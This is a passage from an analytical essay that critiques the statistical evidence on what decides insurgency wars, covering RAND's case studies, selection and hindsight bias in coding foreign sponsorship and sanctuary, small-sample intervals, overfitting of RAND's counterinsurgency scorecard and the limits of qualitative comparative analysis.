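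The effect of these omissions on trends over time is also unsettled. A people whom a colonial army destroyed in the 1840s may have left too little evidence to meet Lyall and Wilson's requirement of a clear record. If those people fought as guerrillas, the data omit an incumbent victory, and nineteenth-century incumbents did even better than the published figures suggest. But modern data also omit incumbent victories, including most of the quick ones in Lewis's African cases.

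In Lyall and Wilson's simplest model, the incumbent's chance of winning fell by 42 percentage points once armies mechanised. The true fall depends on how many wars are missing from each period. Assume that incumbents won all the missing wars:

| Share of wars recorded | Incumbents won before | Incumbents won after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in both periods | 80% | 38% | 42 points |
| 20% before, 90% after | 96% | 44% | 52 points |
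| 20% before, 50% after | 96% | 69% | 27 points |

If the modern record is nearly complete, the decline was steeper than the published figures suggest. If half of modern wars are missing, the decline was much shallower, even if a far larger share of the older wars is missing. Incumbents still do worse in the later period in all three rows. That result would reverse only if the share of wars recorded were less than a third as high in the modern period as in the older one, which seems unlikely given how much news coverage has improved.

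## Whether sanctuary and sponsorship cause victory

Foreign sponsors may choose rebels who were going to win anyway, so even a complete record of how often sponsored rebels win could not show whether the help caused their victories. This is an example of endogeneity, which arises when the outcome, people's expectations of it, or something else that drives it also shapes the supposed cause. Whether sanctuary causes victory matters to a government deciding where to send its troops. Closing a border could win the war if it does, but may achieve little if sanctuary is only a sign that rebels are strong or have powerful friends.

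### What the counts show

Connable and Libicki published the outcomes of their 89 wars by type of support and by type of sanctuary. In this table, the last column leaves out wars that were still going on:

| | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing | Insurgents' share of finished wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsor that stayed | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 70% |
| State sponsor that withdrew | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 12% |
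| Non-state backers only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 6% |
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 48% |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 30% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 14% |

Insurgents with a state sponsor won 21 wars and lost 11, or about two to one. These include groups whose sponsor withdrew completely, which won 2 and lost 8. Without those groups, the record is 19 wins and 3 losses, or more than six to one.

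Some figures in the study's text differ from its tables. Connable and Libicki write that insurgents with no outside support won three of 18 wars, but their table shows one win in 17 finished wars. They also give rebels without sanctuary a one-in-seven chance of winning "out of decided cases", but that figure, 3 of 21, includes mixed outcomes. Among wars with a clear winner, these rebels won 3 of 16, or nearly one in five. These errors don't change the direction of either pattern.

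The claim that only voluntary sanctuary helps rebels is poorly supported. It is based on the finding that rebels with unwilling hosts did no better than average, but that average includes all the rebels with willing hosts. Rebels with unwilling hosts won 3 of 10 finished wars, while those with no sanctuary won 3 of 21. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the data cannot show whether involuntary sanctuary helps.

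Lyall and Wilson score outside help for rebels from 0 to 2, with one point for aid and one for refuge. In the model that covers all their wars, the coefficient on this score is −0.84, so each point multiplies the incumbent's odds of winning by about 0.43. An incumbent with a 60 per cent chance of winning against rebels who have no outside help would have about a 22 per cent chance against rebels who have both aid and refuge.

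For 1918–2005, Lyall and Wilson report that moving from 0 to 2 on the scale cuts the incumbent's chance of victory by 87 per cent, with an interval from 52 to 119. For the years after 1945, the reduction is 68 per cent, with an interval from 22 to 111. A probability cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the upper ends of both intervals cannot be taken literally.

The scale gives aid and refuge equal weight. It also does not record whether the host was willing, so it cannot be used to check Connable and Libicki's distinction between voluntary and involuntary sanctuary.

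### Sponsors choose whom to back

An invented example shows how sponsors' choices can produce a correlation even when sponsorship has no effect. Suppose there are 200 rebellions. Half are strong and win 60 per cent of the time, and half are weak and win 20 per cent of the time. Foreign states back 80 of the 100 strong groups and 20 of the 100 weak ones, and their help changes nothing. The win rates are then

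sponsored groups: (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 52%

unsponsored groups: (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.2) / 100 = 28%

A researcher who could not see which groups were strong would find that sponsored rebels win nearly twice as often. If sponsors preferred weak groups, the same useless help would look harmful:

| Groups that sponsors back | Sponsored groups that win | Unsponsored groups that win |
|---|---|---|
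| 80% of strong, 20% of weak | 52% | 28% |
| 50% of strong, 50% of weak | 40% | 40% |
| 20% of strong, 80% of weak | 28% | 52% |

The direction of the bias in the real figures depends on how sponsors choose which groups to support. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, studied this with data on individual rebel groups. They treat support as a bargain in which a state must offer help and the rebels must accept its conditions. They found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support. A plausible explanation is that the weakest groups have little to offer a sponsor, while the strongest can do without one.

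A preference for moderately strong groups has a less obvious effect than a preference for strong ones. The example can be extended with 100 moderately strong groups that each have a 40 per cent chance of winning. If sponsors back 80 per cent of these groups, 20 per cent of the strong and 20 per cent of the weak, sponsored and unsponsored groups both win 40 per cent of the time, so the sponsors' choices create no false gap. With 400 weak groups instead of 100, sponsored groups win 33 per cent of the time and unsponsored ones 29 per cent. If the record omits the weak groups altogether, sponsored groups win 44 per cent of the time and unsponsored ones 56 per cent, so help that has no effect appears to reduce the chance of winning.

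Salehyan and colleagues also found that rebels were more likely to get support in three other circumstances, which could bias the comparison in different directions:

- **The government has foreign backing.** Sponsored rebels then tend to face reinforced opponents, which would make sponsorship look less useful than it is.
- **The rebels have a constituency abroad**, such as people of the same ethnic group in a neighbouring country. These people may send money and recruits of their own, and a researcher could wrongly credit the results to the sponsoring state.
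- **The government has an international rival.** A rival may want to damage the government whether or not the rebels can win.

The last of these fits *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, which describes funding and harbouring rebels as one of the most common ways for states to confront foreign enemies. A sponsor with this motive has less reason to choose rebels who are likely to win, because a rebellion that fails after ten years may still have weakened the sponsor's enemy. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument, in which sponsors back likely winners.

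The regressions cannot settle whether sanctuary and sponsorship cause victory, because they do not compare sponsored rebels with unsponsored rebels of similar strength. Lyall and Wilson adjust for the incumbent's power, army and political system, and for the terrain, but not for how strong the rebels were before they received help. Connable and Libicki's regression on their 73 finished wars accounts for whether the rebels had a clear chain of command, but not for how many fighters they had or how competent they were.

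Choices of this kind may also explain why foreign help appears to do so little for governments. In the 89 wars, governments with direct foreign military support won four and lost five, while those with no significant support won 22 and lost 17. This is more likely because governments seek foreign troops when they are in trouble than because foreign troops help only rebels. Connable and Libicki similarly warn that the war may already have turned by the time outside forces arrive.

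### Sponsors abandon losers

Connable and Libicki claim that losing a sponsor cripples an insurgency. In their data, rebels won 70 per cent of finished wars in which the sponsor stayed and 12 per cent of those in which it left. But sponsors can see who is winning when they decide whether to leave, so some may have left because the rebels were already losing.

Suppose 100 rebel groups have sponsors, and 50 will win and 50 will lose whatever the sponsors do. The sponsors desert 25 of the losing groups and 5 of the winning ones. Then 5 of the 30 deserted groups win (17 per cent), compared with 45 of the 70 others (64 per cent). These rates are close to the real ones, even though the sponsors' departure had no effect in this example.

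China gave UNITA a few weapons and some training during Angola's independence war but never committed itself fully. Connable and Libicki describe China as switching its support from one group to another as their fortunes changed. When a sponsor behaves like this, its departure is partly a result of the rebels' failure.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who drop out of a trial. If the sickest patients stop taking a drug, those who finish the course will look healthier even if the drug is useless. The usual remedy is to compare everyone who was assigned the drug with everyone who was not, including the dropouts. For insurgencies, the nearest equivalent is to group the wars by whether the rebels ever had a state sponsor:

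| State sponsorship | Finished wars | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|
| At some point | 44 | 21 (48%) |
| Never | 29 | 5 (17%) |

The gap is still large, at 31 percentage points, but much smaller than the 58 points between groups that kept their sponsor and groups that lost it. This comparison removes the bias from sponsors leaving. Because sponsorship was not randomly assigned, bias remains from how sponsors chose groups and from sponsors who joined late because the rebels were already winning.

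Connable and Libicki's regression includes the loss of a sponsor in its measure of state support. It gives rebels 2 points if they had state support and kept it, 1 if they never had it, and 0 if they had it and lost it. It scores outcomes as 3 for a government victory, 2 for a mixed outcome and 0 for an insurgent victory. On that scale, wars in which the sponsor left average 2.24, as do wars in which there was never a state sponsor. The data therefore don't support scoring groups that lost a sponsor below groups that never had one.

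State support is one of only two statistically significant predictors in this regression (coefficient −0.59, standard error 0.15). Some of its strength must come from how it is scored, because the event it records may have happened after the rebels began to lose.

The best evidence that losing a sponsor harms rebels comes from sponsors who left for reasons unrelated to how the rebels were faring. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border to Greek Communist rebels who had relied on his country for refuge and supplies, and the war was over by the end of the year. Tito closed the border because the Greek party had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with Yugoslavia, and not, as far as the record shows, because the rebels were losing.

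Even here the effect is hard to isolate. In late 1947 the rebels began fighting in the open, which suited the larger and better-armed Greek army. That army roughly doubled in size during the war, received substantial American help and gained a capable new commander. By early summer 1949, before Tito acted, the rebels were already on the defensive. Connable and Libicki judge that the loss of Yugoslavia was essential to the rebels' collapse, but they also describe the army by mid-1949 as more than capable of beating a force a tenth of its size. The closed border may only have hastened the rebels' defeat.

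The Kurdish rebellion in Iraq is a clearer case. It collapsed within weeks after Iran cut off its support in 1975 as part of a border settlement with Iraq. Iran gained territory from the settlement, so it was less likely to be reacting to events on the battlefield. The speed of the collapse also suggests that the rebels depended heavily on Iranian help. One or two cases like this are better evidence than the one-to-four ratio that withdrawing support can destroy a rebellion, but they do not show how often it does.

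### Weak states and weak neighbours

State weakness could also explain the correlation. A government that cannot police its borders may both attract foreign meddling and be easy to defeat. Sponsored rebels would then win more often because they fight weaker governments, even if the sponsorship achieved nothing.

The available evidence gives this explanation limited support. In *The Enemy of My Enemy Deserves My Support*, an earlier version of their study of sponsors, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) found that the country characteristics researchers usually link to the outbreak of civil war seemed unrelated to whether rebels received foreign support. If sponsors are not drawn to countries with these characteristics, this kind of weakness cannot explain much of the correlation between sponsorship and victory. The finding leaves out some forms of weakness, such as a divided army, and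 it concerns foreign support in general rather than any particular kind.

Sanctuary may depend more directly on state weakness, because some host governments cannot keep rebels out. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, a RAND study by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, gives the example of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, which had a haven in Tajikistan because the Tajik government did not control its borders. Lebanon hosted Palestinian groups for many years. Weak states often have weak neighbours, so rebels who find refuge in a weak state may also tend to face a weak government at home.

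Involuntary sanctuary is still useful to researchers, because an unwilling host has not selected the rebels for their prospects. If a safe place to rest were enough to win wars, rebels with unwilling hosts should do clearly better than rebels with no refuge. Rebels with unwilling hosts won 3 of 10 finished wars, compared with 3 of 21 for rebels with no refuge, but these are too few cases to rely on. The difference could also be due to the rebels' strength, since only rebels who are already strong may be able to stay in a country against its government's wishes.

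Voluntary sanctuary usually comes with other help. Connable and Libicki note that five of the 14 groups with involuntary sanctuary had no outside support and three had only limited support. They suggest that sanctuary may matter mainly as a sign of wider support from the host. In their regression, which adjusts for state support, the coefficient for sanctuary is −0.26 with a standard error of 0.13, just short of conventional significance. The data therefore do not clearly show that sanctuary has an effect beyond that of the money and weapons that tend to come with it.

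The claim about refuges inside the country is weaker still. Connable and Libicki write that internal sanctuary is very valuable, perhaps as valuable as a willing neighbour. They also counted the insurgencies that held territory before the end of the war, which usually meant keeping government forces out. Those that held territory won 22 wars and lost 23, while those that did not won four and lost five. They report no correlation between holding territory and winning. Internal sanctuary and territorial control are not identical, since rebels can hide in a district that the government controls, but one would expect them to have similar effects.

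Losing an internal refuge can also be part of losing the war. When American troops and tribal militias drove al Qaeda in Iraq out of its rural bases in Anbar province in 2006–08, the insurgency there collapsed. Connable and Libicki see a strong correlation between the two events but acknowledge that many other factors contributed. A government that takes the rebels' last base has usually beaten them, so the loss of the base cannot independently explain the defeat.

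### Coders who know the ending

Hindsight can create a correlation between sponsorship and victory even if sponsors choose groups at random. The analysts who coded Connable and Libicki's predictors knew how the finished wars had ended. Their first survey focused on why governments had won or lost, and each case came with a written account of the war's course and outcome.

This matters most where the definition of a predictor calls for judgement. The survey counts international support only if it was "of material significance". If rebels received a few shiploads of rifles in a ten-year war and lost, an analyst may conclude that the shipments were too small to matter and record no support. The same shipments would look significant if the rebels had won.

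The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, rebels win 50 and receive the same small amount of foreign aid in all 100. If analysts call the aid significant in 35 of the victories and 20 of the defeats, the coding alone will make it appear that supported rebels win 64 per cent of the time (35 of 55) and unsupported rebels 33 per cent (15 of 45).

Connable and Libicki's discussion of UNITA shows how hard it is to judge an insurgency's outside support without being influenced by the result. UNITA lost its war against the government of independent Angola, although at least a dozen states, including the United States, helped it at various times, and South Africa invaded on its side in 1975. Connable and Libicki attribute its failure largely to inconsistent support, because no sponsor fully committed itself. If UNITA had taken the capital, historians might well have cited the same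 sponsors as the reason for its victory. They recognise the difficulty, and write that proving inadequate support to be the main cause of a defeat "may be an exercise in futility".

Other predictors in the study have the same weakness. Governments whose strength was coded as "low or falling" won seven wars and lost 17. But a government that is losing a war will usually be losing strength too, so the category partly measures the defeat it is meant to explain. Under the survey instructions, analysts were to rate a government's underlying strength and not count temporary reductions, but they would find it hard to separate the two when looking back at a government that fell.

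Lyall and Wilson took their data on outside support from case histories and earlier studies, including one by the defence scholar Jeffrey Record. Connable and Libicki quote Record's conclusion that outside assistance commonly enables insurgents to win. His coding may be accurate, but a study that argues for a relationship is not an ideal source of data for testing it.

Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by giving coders only documents written before a fixed date. They could also replace judgements such as "significant" with quantities, such as tonnes of weapons or numbers of trainers. Both methods are slow, and the quantities are often secret. A quicker check is to have a second group code the same wars without being told how they ended, though this works poorly for famous wars such as Vietnam.

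### Designs that come closer to a cause

The simplest precaution is to lag a predictor, meaning to measure it before the war starts, as Lyall and Wilson do for mechanisation, political system and national power. They mention no lag for foreign support, and one would be hard to apply because many rebel groups do not exist a year before their war. Lagging also fails to deal with foresight, since a state that expects a group to win can start sending weapons before the first battle.

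Research on insurgent leaders offers a better model. In Connable and Libicki's data, governments that killed or captured a dominant military leader won eight wars and lost three, while those that did not remove such a leader won six and lost 15. This comparison has the same flaw as the one for sponsorship, because an army that is winning is more likely to reach the enemy's leader.

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, using data on 118 attempts in a sample of 90 campaigns. Governments whose attempts succeeded were more likely to defeat the insurgency. This comparison is fairer than one that includes governments that made no attempt, because every government in it had found a target and tried to hit it. Whether an attempt succeeds can also depend on luck, such as whether the leader has just left the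 building. The design assumes that success is close to random once an attempt takes place. Researchers can test this in part by checking whether the two groups of campaigns were similar beforehand.

An equivalent study of sponsorship could compare weapons shipments that reached the rebels with shipments lost to storms or chance inspections. It would have to exclude shipments that the government intercepted through good intelligence, since the same competence might also help the government win the war.

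Another method is matching, in which the researcher pairs each case that has the feature of interest with a similar case that lacks it, then compares the outcomes. Jason Lyall used matching in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010), which draws on the same 286 wars as his work with Wilson. Many scholars had argued that democracies are especially bad at fighting insurgents, often after studying only democracies. Lyall compared democracies with similar autocracies and found no clear evidence that the democracies did worse.

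In the example of 200 rebellions, matching groups by strength would give the right answer. With or without a sponsor, strong groups win 60 per cent of the time and weak groups win 20 per cent, so the false gap between sponsored and unsponsored groups disappears. But the researcher must use a measure of each group's strength from before the sponsor arrived. Matching on the size of the rebel army in the middle of the war would not work, because the sponsor may have paid for that army.

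An instrument avoids the need to measure the rebels' strength. It is something that makes sponsorship more likely but affects the outcome of the war in no other way. International rivalry is a possible candidate, since Salehyan and colleagues link it to foreign support. With invented figures, suppose that 60 per cent of rebels get a sponsor when the government has a foreign rival and 30 per cent when it does not, and that rebels win 40 and 34 per cent of these wars. The estimated effect of sponsorship is

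(40 − 34) / (60 − 30) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. The rival might also keep part of the government's army busy on the border, however. If that alone raises the rebels' chances by three points, only three of the six points come from sponsorship and the true effect is 10 percentage points. A small error in the assumption has doubled the estimate. One rough test is to look at wars in which the rebels had no sponsor. If rebels still do better there when the government has a rival, the assumption is probably wrong.

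The end of the Cold War resembles a natural experiment, because it cut off aid to many rebel groups at once for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. However, it also cut off aid to governments, so a comparison of wars before and after it would mix the effects of losing support on both sides. In Afghanistan, for example, Soviet money and weapons kept the communist government in power for more than two years after Soviet troops left in 1989, and the government fell in 1992, after that aid had ended.

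### How much selection would be needed

Sensitivity analysis does not remove a hidden factor, but it shows how powerful one would have to be to produce the observed result. If sponsorship has no effect and strength is the only hidden factor, the sponsored groups' win rate divided by the unsponsored groups' win rate is

[1 + (g − 1) × a] / [1 + (g − 1) × b]

Here g is a strong group's chance of winning divided by a weak group's, a is the share of sponsored groups that are strong, and b is the share of unsponsored groups that are strong. In the first example, g is 3, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so the ratio is 2.6 / 1.4, or about 1.9.

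In RAND's 89-case study, rebels who ever had a state sponsor won 48 per cent of finished wars and the others won 17 per cent, a ratio of about 2.8. Selection as strong as in the example would therefore not explain the whole gap. For the same values of a and b to explain all of it, strong groups would have to be about eight times as likely to win as weak ones. If sponsors were more selective, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, strong groups would have to be only about four times as likely to win.

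This suggests that selection by strength alone is unlikely to explain the full difference, but the ratio is imprecise. It rests on 26 insurgent victories, only five of them by groups without a state sponsor, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 to 6.5. Mild selection could explain a ratio near the bottom of that range. The calculation also assumes that the codes are right, so it does not correct for any hindsight bias in the coding. It does not account for groups that never entered the record either, a gap that Rubin and Malone also note in earlier datasets on armed groups.

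The evidence that sponsorship causes victory is strongest where the sponsor's own forces intervened. In Connable and Libicki's data, six insurgencies for secession or autonomy ended in government defeat, and in three of them the rebels had a major military power on their side. India fought for Bangladesh, NATO fought for Kosovo, and Russia's 14th Army supported the separatists in Moldova. Historians can trace how the intervention led to the outcome in wars like these, and it is hard to see how the rebels would have won so quickly on their own.

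Wars with a large share of foreign soldiers on the insurgent side may also inflate the apparent value of more ordinary help, because the count of state sponsors treats sending an army the same as supplying rifles. Insurgencies of this kind won six wars and lost one. If all seven also had a state sponsor, which seems likely, excluding them reduces the record of sponsored insurgencies from 21 wins and 11 losses to 15 wins and 10 losses, or from about two to one to three to two. Neither ratio accounts for how sponsors choose which insurgencies to support.

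## What small samples can show

Only five insurgent victories in RAND's 89-case study came without a state sponsor, so different endings in two or three wars would noticeably change the estimated effect of sponsorship. Most findings about who wins insurgencies rest on similarly small counts. Researchers can correct coding errors and add missing wars, but they cannot produce new cases by experiment, so they can settle only a few questions with the few dozen cases available.

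### How precise the counts are

RAND ran no significance tests for its 30-case study. It argued that the 30 wars were all the insurgencies that had begun and ended between 1978 and 2008, so there was no larger population to draw conclusions about. That argument is fair if the aim is to describe those years, but RAND used the results to advise governments on future wars. For that purpose, the 30 wars are only a sample of what can happen. If the same governments had fought the same wars again, a few would probably have ended differently. Sampling error is the difference that chance produces between the rate in a limited set of cases and the underlying rate.

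An exact confidence interval shows how large the gap could be. In Connable and Libicki's data, anocracies, or pseudo-democracies, won one of their eight decided wars. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is the success rate p at which a result of one win or none would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ = 0.025

The solution, about 0.53, is the upper limit. The same reasoning from the other side gives a lower limit of 0.003. Anocracies might therefore win anywhere from almost none of their wars to slightly more than half.

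| Count | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anocracies that won, 1 of 8 | 13% | 0.3–53% |
| Outside occupiers that lost, 3 of 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| Governments with a positive score on the first scorecard that won, 8 of 8 | 100% | 63–100% |
| Governments with a positive score on the second scorecard that won, 28 of 28 | 100% | 88–100% |
| Governments using "crush them" that lost, 23 of 33 | 70% | 51–84% |
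| Other governments in the 59 core wars that lost, 8 of 26 | 31% | 14–52% |

RAND's 30-case study included three occupiers. RAND acknowledged that three cases were too few to judge whether foreign forces fare differently, although American forces fighting abroad would always be foreign forces. A researcher would need about 96 independent wars to estimate a rate near one half to within ten percentage points either way, and none of RAND's datasets contains that many.

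Comparing two groups is sometimes more informative than looking at one. In Connable and Libicki's data, governments other than anocracies won 27 of their 46 decided wars (59 per cent). Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between their win rate and that of the anocracies only about 2 per cent of the time.

RAND calls the combination of escalating repression and collective punishment "crush them." Among the 59 core wars in the 71-case study, the loss rate was 39 percentage points higher for governments that did this than for those that didn't, with a rough interval from 15 to 63 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in 1,000. Taken by itself, this is good evidence of a correlation, but RAND also ran many other tests.

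### Hundreds of factors, dozens of wars

A test with a 5 per cent error rate will, on average, wrongly find a connection for one in 20 factors that have none. RAND coded nearly 300 factors for its 71-case study. If none of them were related to who won, testing each at that rate would still produce about 15 false findings (300 × 0.05), and the results alone would not show that they were false.

The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. RAND evaluated 24 concepts, so each would need a p-value below 0.05 / 24, or about 2 in 1,000. The "crush them" gap, at 4 in 1,000, narrowly fails. But these tests overlap, which makes the correction stricter than necessary, so the failure does not show that the gap is due to chance.

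RAND rated 17 of the 24 concepts as strongly supported, judging each by how closely it matched the outcomes. If all 24 were useless, one or two would be expected to pass at the 5 per cent level, so luck cannot account for 17. But RAND used some of the same factors to represent several concepts, so the 17 results are not independent. In the 30-case study, whether people in government-held areas felt secure counted towards five different approaches, and an analyst who misjudged this factor would have affected the results for all five.

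RAND's analysts also drew new factors from the written case histories and tested them across the cases. When a pattern in the numbers made no sense, they returned to the histories for further hypotheses. This is a good way to find ideas but a weak way to test them. Suppose an analyst reads that governments trained village guards in three wars they won, and then codes village guards in all 59 wars. Those three wars are certain to support the idea that village guards help governments win, because they are where the idea came from.

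In an appendix to the 30-case study, RAND answered several objections of this kind. It pointed out that the approaches came from existing writing on counterinsurgency, so there were reasons to expect them to work. It made no strong causal claims, and it argued that its main findings were too strong for a few coding errors to overturn. It replied "so be it" to the charge that it had merely found that governments win by doing what winners do.

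The first point carries some weight, since an idea published before the coding began cannot have come from the data. But RAND chose and revised the factors that represented each approach while it was coding. It also dropped some factors because they had no analytical value, so it tried more than the 76 it kept.

The later study provides a rough check, because it added 29 core wars that had played no part in the first results. If RAND kept its earlier codes, subtraction gives the record in the new wars:

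| Wars | "Crush them" governments that lost | Other governments that lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 50 points |
| Added 29 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 13 points |
| All 59 | 23 of 33 (70%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 39 points |

Most of the evidence against repression therefore comes from the wars in which RAND first noticed the pattern. In the added wars, eight of the 13 governments that used "crush them" won. The rough interval for the gap in those wars is −20 to 47 points, which is too wide to confirm or refute the original finding. The added wars are also older, and they exclude the colonial and apartheid-era cases that RAND removed, some of which repressive governments lost.

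Another finding held up much better. In the first 30 wars, all eight winning governments had disrupted at least three kinds of tangible support for the rebels, such as recruits, weapons, money and refuge, and none of the 22 losing governments had. In the 29 added wars, all 20 winners had done so and only two of the nine losers had, so the rule classified 27 of those wars correctly. As with the loss of a sanctuary, however, the disruption may be partly a result of winning.

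### How the scorecard sorted every war

RAND's best-known result is its scorecard of good and bad practices. The first version listed 15 good practices and 12 bad ones, and a war's score was the number of good practices minus the number of bad ones. All eight governments that won scored +5 or more, and all 22 that lost scored 0 or less. RAND called this perfect prediction in its 2010 study. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) wrote that the balance "discriminates" the cases, which is more accurate because RAND already knew the outcomes when it built the score.

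RAND put a practice on the scorecard if earlier writing gave strong grounds for it or if it was strongly related to the outcomes of these same wars. A score built the second way will fit these wars better than new ones because it captures accidents of the cases along with any real pattern, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

To see how far overfitting can go, suppose that all 76 factors were coin tosses with no connection to who won. The share of winners with a given factor would still differ from the share of losers, typically by about

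√(0.25/8 + 0.25/22) = 0.21

A researcher who kept the 15 factors most favourable to the winners and the 12 least favourable would be choosing the largest of these accidents. They would average about 0.29 and 0.31, so the winners' average score would exceed the losers' by roughly

15 × 0.29 + 12 × 0.31 ≈ 8 points

By a rough calculation, such a meaningless score would sort all 30 wars perfectly in about one attempt in three, but it would do no better than guessing on new wars.

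In RAND's data the winners averaged 9.3 on the scorecard and the losers −5.3, a gap of nearly 15 points. That is too large to come only from a lucky choice of practices, and RAND did not choose them purely by how well they fit the data. The scorecard also weights every item equally, which leaves less room for overfitting than tuned weights would. The gap therefore reflects either a real difference between the two groups or a systematic bias. Hindsight bias is one possibility, since several items, such as whether the state was competent, call for judgement.

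RAND also chose many of the cut-offs by looking at the outcomes. For example, it used seven factors to measure strategic communication, the effort to keep a government's messages credible and consistent with its actions. It counted a government as practising strategic communication if at least two factors were present, a standard that all eight winners and two losers met. Had RAND required at least half, only four winners and no losers would have qualified. RAND defended its choice by correctly noting that a higher standard makes the practice an even surer sign of victory, but the higher standard also misses half of the victories. RAND conceded that its method showed each approach in the best possible light.

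The 71-case study again reported a perfect separation of wins from losses, this time in 59 core wars. Every loss scored −1 or below and every win +2 or above. But RAND had changed the scorecard. It replaced three of the 15 good practices, including democracy and air dominance, with three others. It dropped six of the 12 bad ones, including foreign occupation and forced resettlement, and added five. It also relaxed the standard for government legitimacy.

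The second perfect sort does not confirm the first scorecard, because RAND revised the list after seeing more wars. A test of the first scorecard would apply its original 27 items and cut-offs to the wars that RAND added later. The revised list may also need revising after another 30 wars.

### Which practices matter most

Even an accurate scorecard cannot show which of its items matter. To find out, RAND used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for studies with too many cases to compare by hand and too few for ordinary regression.

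The researcher first codes each factor as present or absent and lists every combination found in the data, with its outcome. A computer then removes whatever makes no difference. If governments win with practices A and B together, and also win with A but without B, then B is irrelevant to those victories and the rule shortens to A alone:

(A and B) or (A and not B) = A

The computer repeats this step until it cannot shorten the rule further. The result is a minimal combination of factors that accounts for the outcomes.

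RAND applied the method to the 12 government approaches with the strongest support. Twelve yes-or-no factors allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, but only 18 of them occurred in the 30 wars. Three victorious governments had used all 12 approaches, and ten defeated ones had used none. Because so few combinations fell between these extremes, the computer found 16 different rules that each sorted every war correctly by outcome.

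Two rules with no practice in common both fit all 30 wars. One combines good strategic communication with reducing the rebels' support from across the border. The other combines pacification, meaning efforts to secure and win over the population, with the ability to adapt to the enemy. This is model dependence, in which the conclusion changes with the model because the data do not settle which one is right. RAND acknowledged the problem, concluding that good practices "run in packs" and that it could not rank them.

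RAND reran the analysis with higher cut-offs and got fewer rules, most of which included good intelligence. It warned readers not to make much of this, because two wars, in Algeria and Burundi, largely determined the result. The result was clearer for the 59 core wars, where every winning government had reduced the rebels' tangible support, shown commitment and adapted to the enemy, and no losing government had done all three. However, the first study had not tested commitment as an approach, so this rule has yet to be tested on wars that weren't used to produce it.

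The political scientists Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015) criticised the method more generally in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*. They replicated three published studies and found that small changes in the researcher's settings could change which combinations appeared to produce the outcome. When they added randomly generated variables, the method often included them in its explanations. They examined a version that allows a factor to be partly present. RAND's version codes each factor as either present or absent, but its results still depend on where RAND drew the line between the two.

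Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, objected that the method offers no way to judge whether a pattern could have arisen by chance. He proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce an equally good result. Reanalysing a study of protest in the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong results could plausibly be due to chance.

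The same idea helps to separate RAND's stronger results from its weaker ones. Eight of the 30 governments disrupted the rebels' tangible support, and those same eight won. There are 5,852,925 ways to distribute eight victories among 30 wars, so a random shuffle would reproduce the match about once in six million attempts. Even if RAND had tried hundreds of factors and cut-offs, luck would be unlikely to explain the match. Hindsight or reverse causation could still explain it, and shuffling cannot detect either. Shuffling also gives no reason to prefer one of the 16 perfect rules to another, so RAND's choice among them is less well supported.

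### Findings that do not help to forecast

A factor can have a real connection with the outcome and still be of little use in predicting it. Researchers use significance tests to judge whether a connection is distinguishable from zero, and with enough cases even a slight one will be. But forecasters need to know how many fewer mistakes they would make by taking the factor into account.

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared statistical significance with predictive accuracy in *The Perils of Policy by P-Value*. They took two influential statistical models of why civil wars break out, one of them Fearon and Laitin's, removed the predictors one at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Removing some statistically significant predictors made almost no difference. When they counted only probabilities above 50 per cent as predictions of war, Fearon and Laitin's model correctly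 predicted none of the outbreaks.

That threshold is strict for an event as rare as the start of a civil war, and a model can still rank countries usefully without reaching it. The study is also about how wars begin, but its method applies equally well to who wins them. Applying it to RAND's scorecard would show whether the scorecard has any value before a war is over.

The scorecard is hard to use in the middle of a war because RAND scored each war in its decisive phase, which analysts could identify only because they knew the ending. In Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan where Armenian separatists fought the government, the separatists had taken most of the territory in the second phase. The army was regaining ground in the third and last phase when Russia imposed a settlement. RAND reasonably judged that the second phase was decisive, but nobody could have made that judgment during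 it.

In these 30 wars, knowing who was ahead before the decisive phase did not help predict who would win. The wars had 56 phases other than the decisive ones. The government was ahead in 26 of these phases, and it went on to win the war after 7 of them (27 per cent). It was behind in the other 30 phases, and it went on to win after 9 of them (30 per cent).

RAND has twice used the scorecard on the war in Afghanistan, both times before the outcome was known. In early 2011 it asked 11 experts to score the war, telling them to assume the worst where conditions varied. The result was +3.5, between the highest-scoring loser and the lowest-scoring winner. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise with the revised list and got +2, level with the lowest-scoring winners, eight years before the Taliban took Kabul.

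This is not a clear-cut failure. Paul and colleagues warned that a perfect record on past wars did not guarantee correct predictions, and that Afghanistan had more bad factors than any past winner. Their experts also feared that the government could not keep up several good practices after foreign troops left. The score may well have turned negative by 2021. But if a score can turn negative before a war ends, a positive score midway through is weak evidence of who will win.

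### Wars that share a cause

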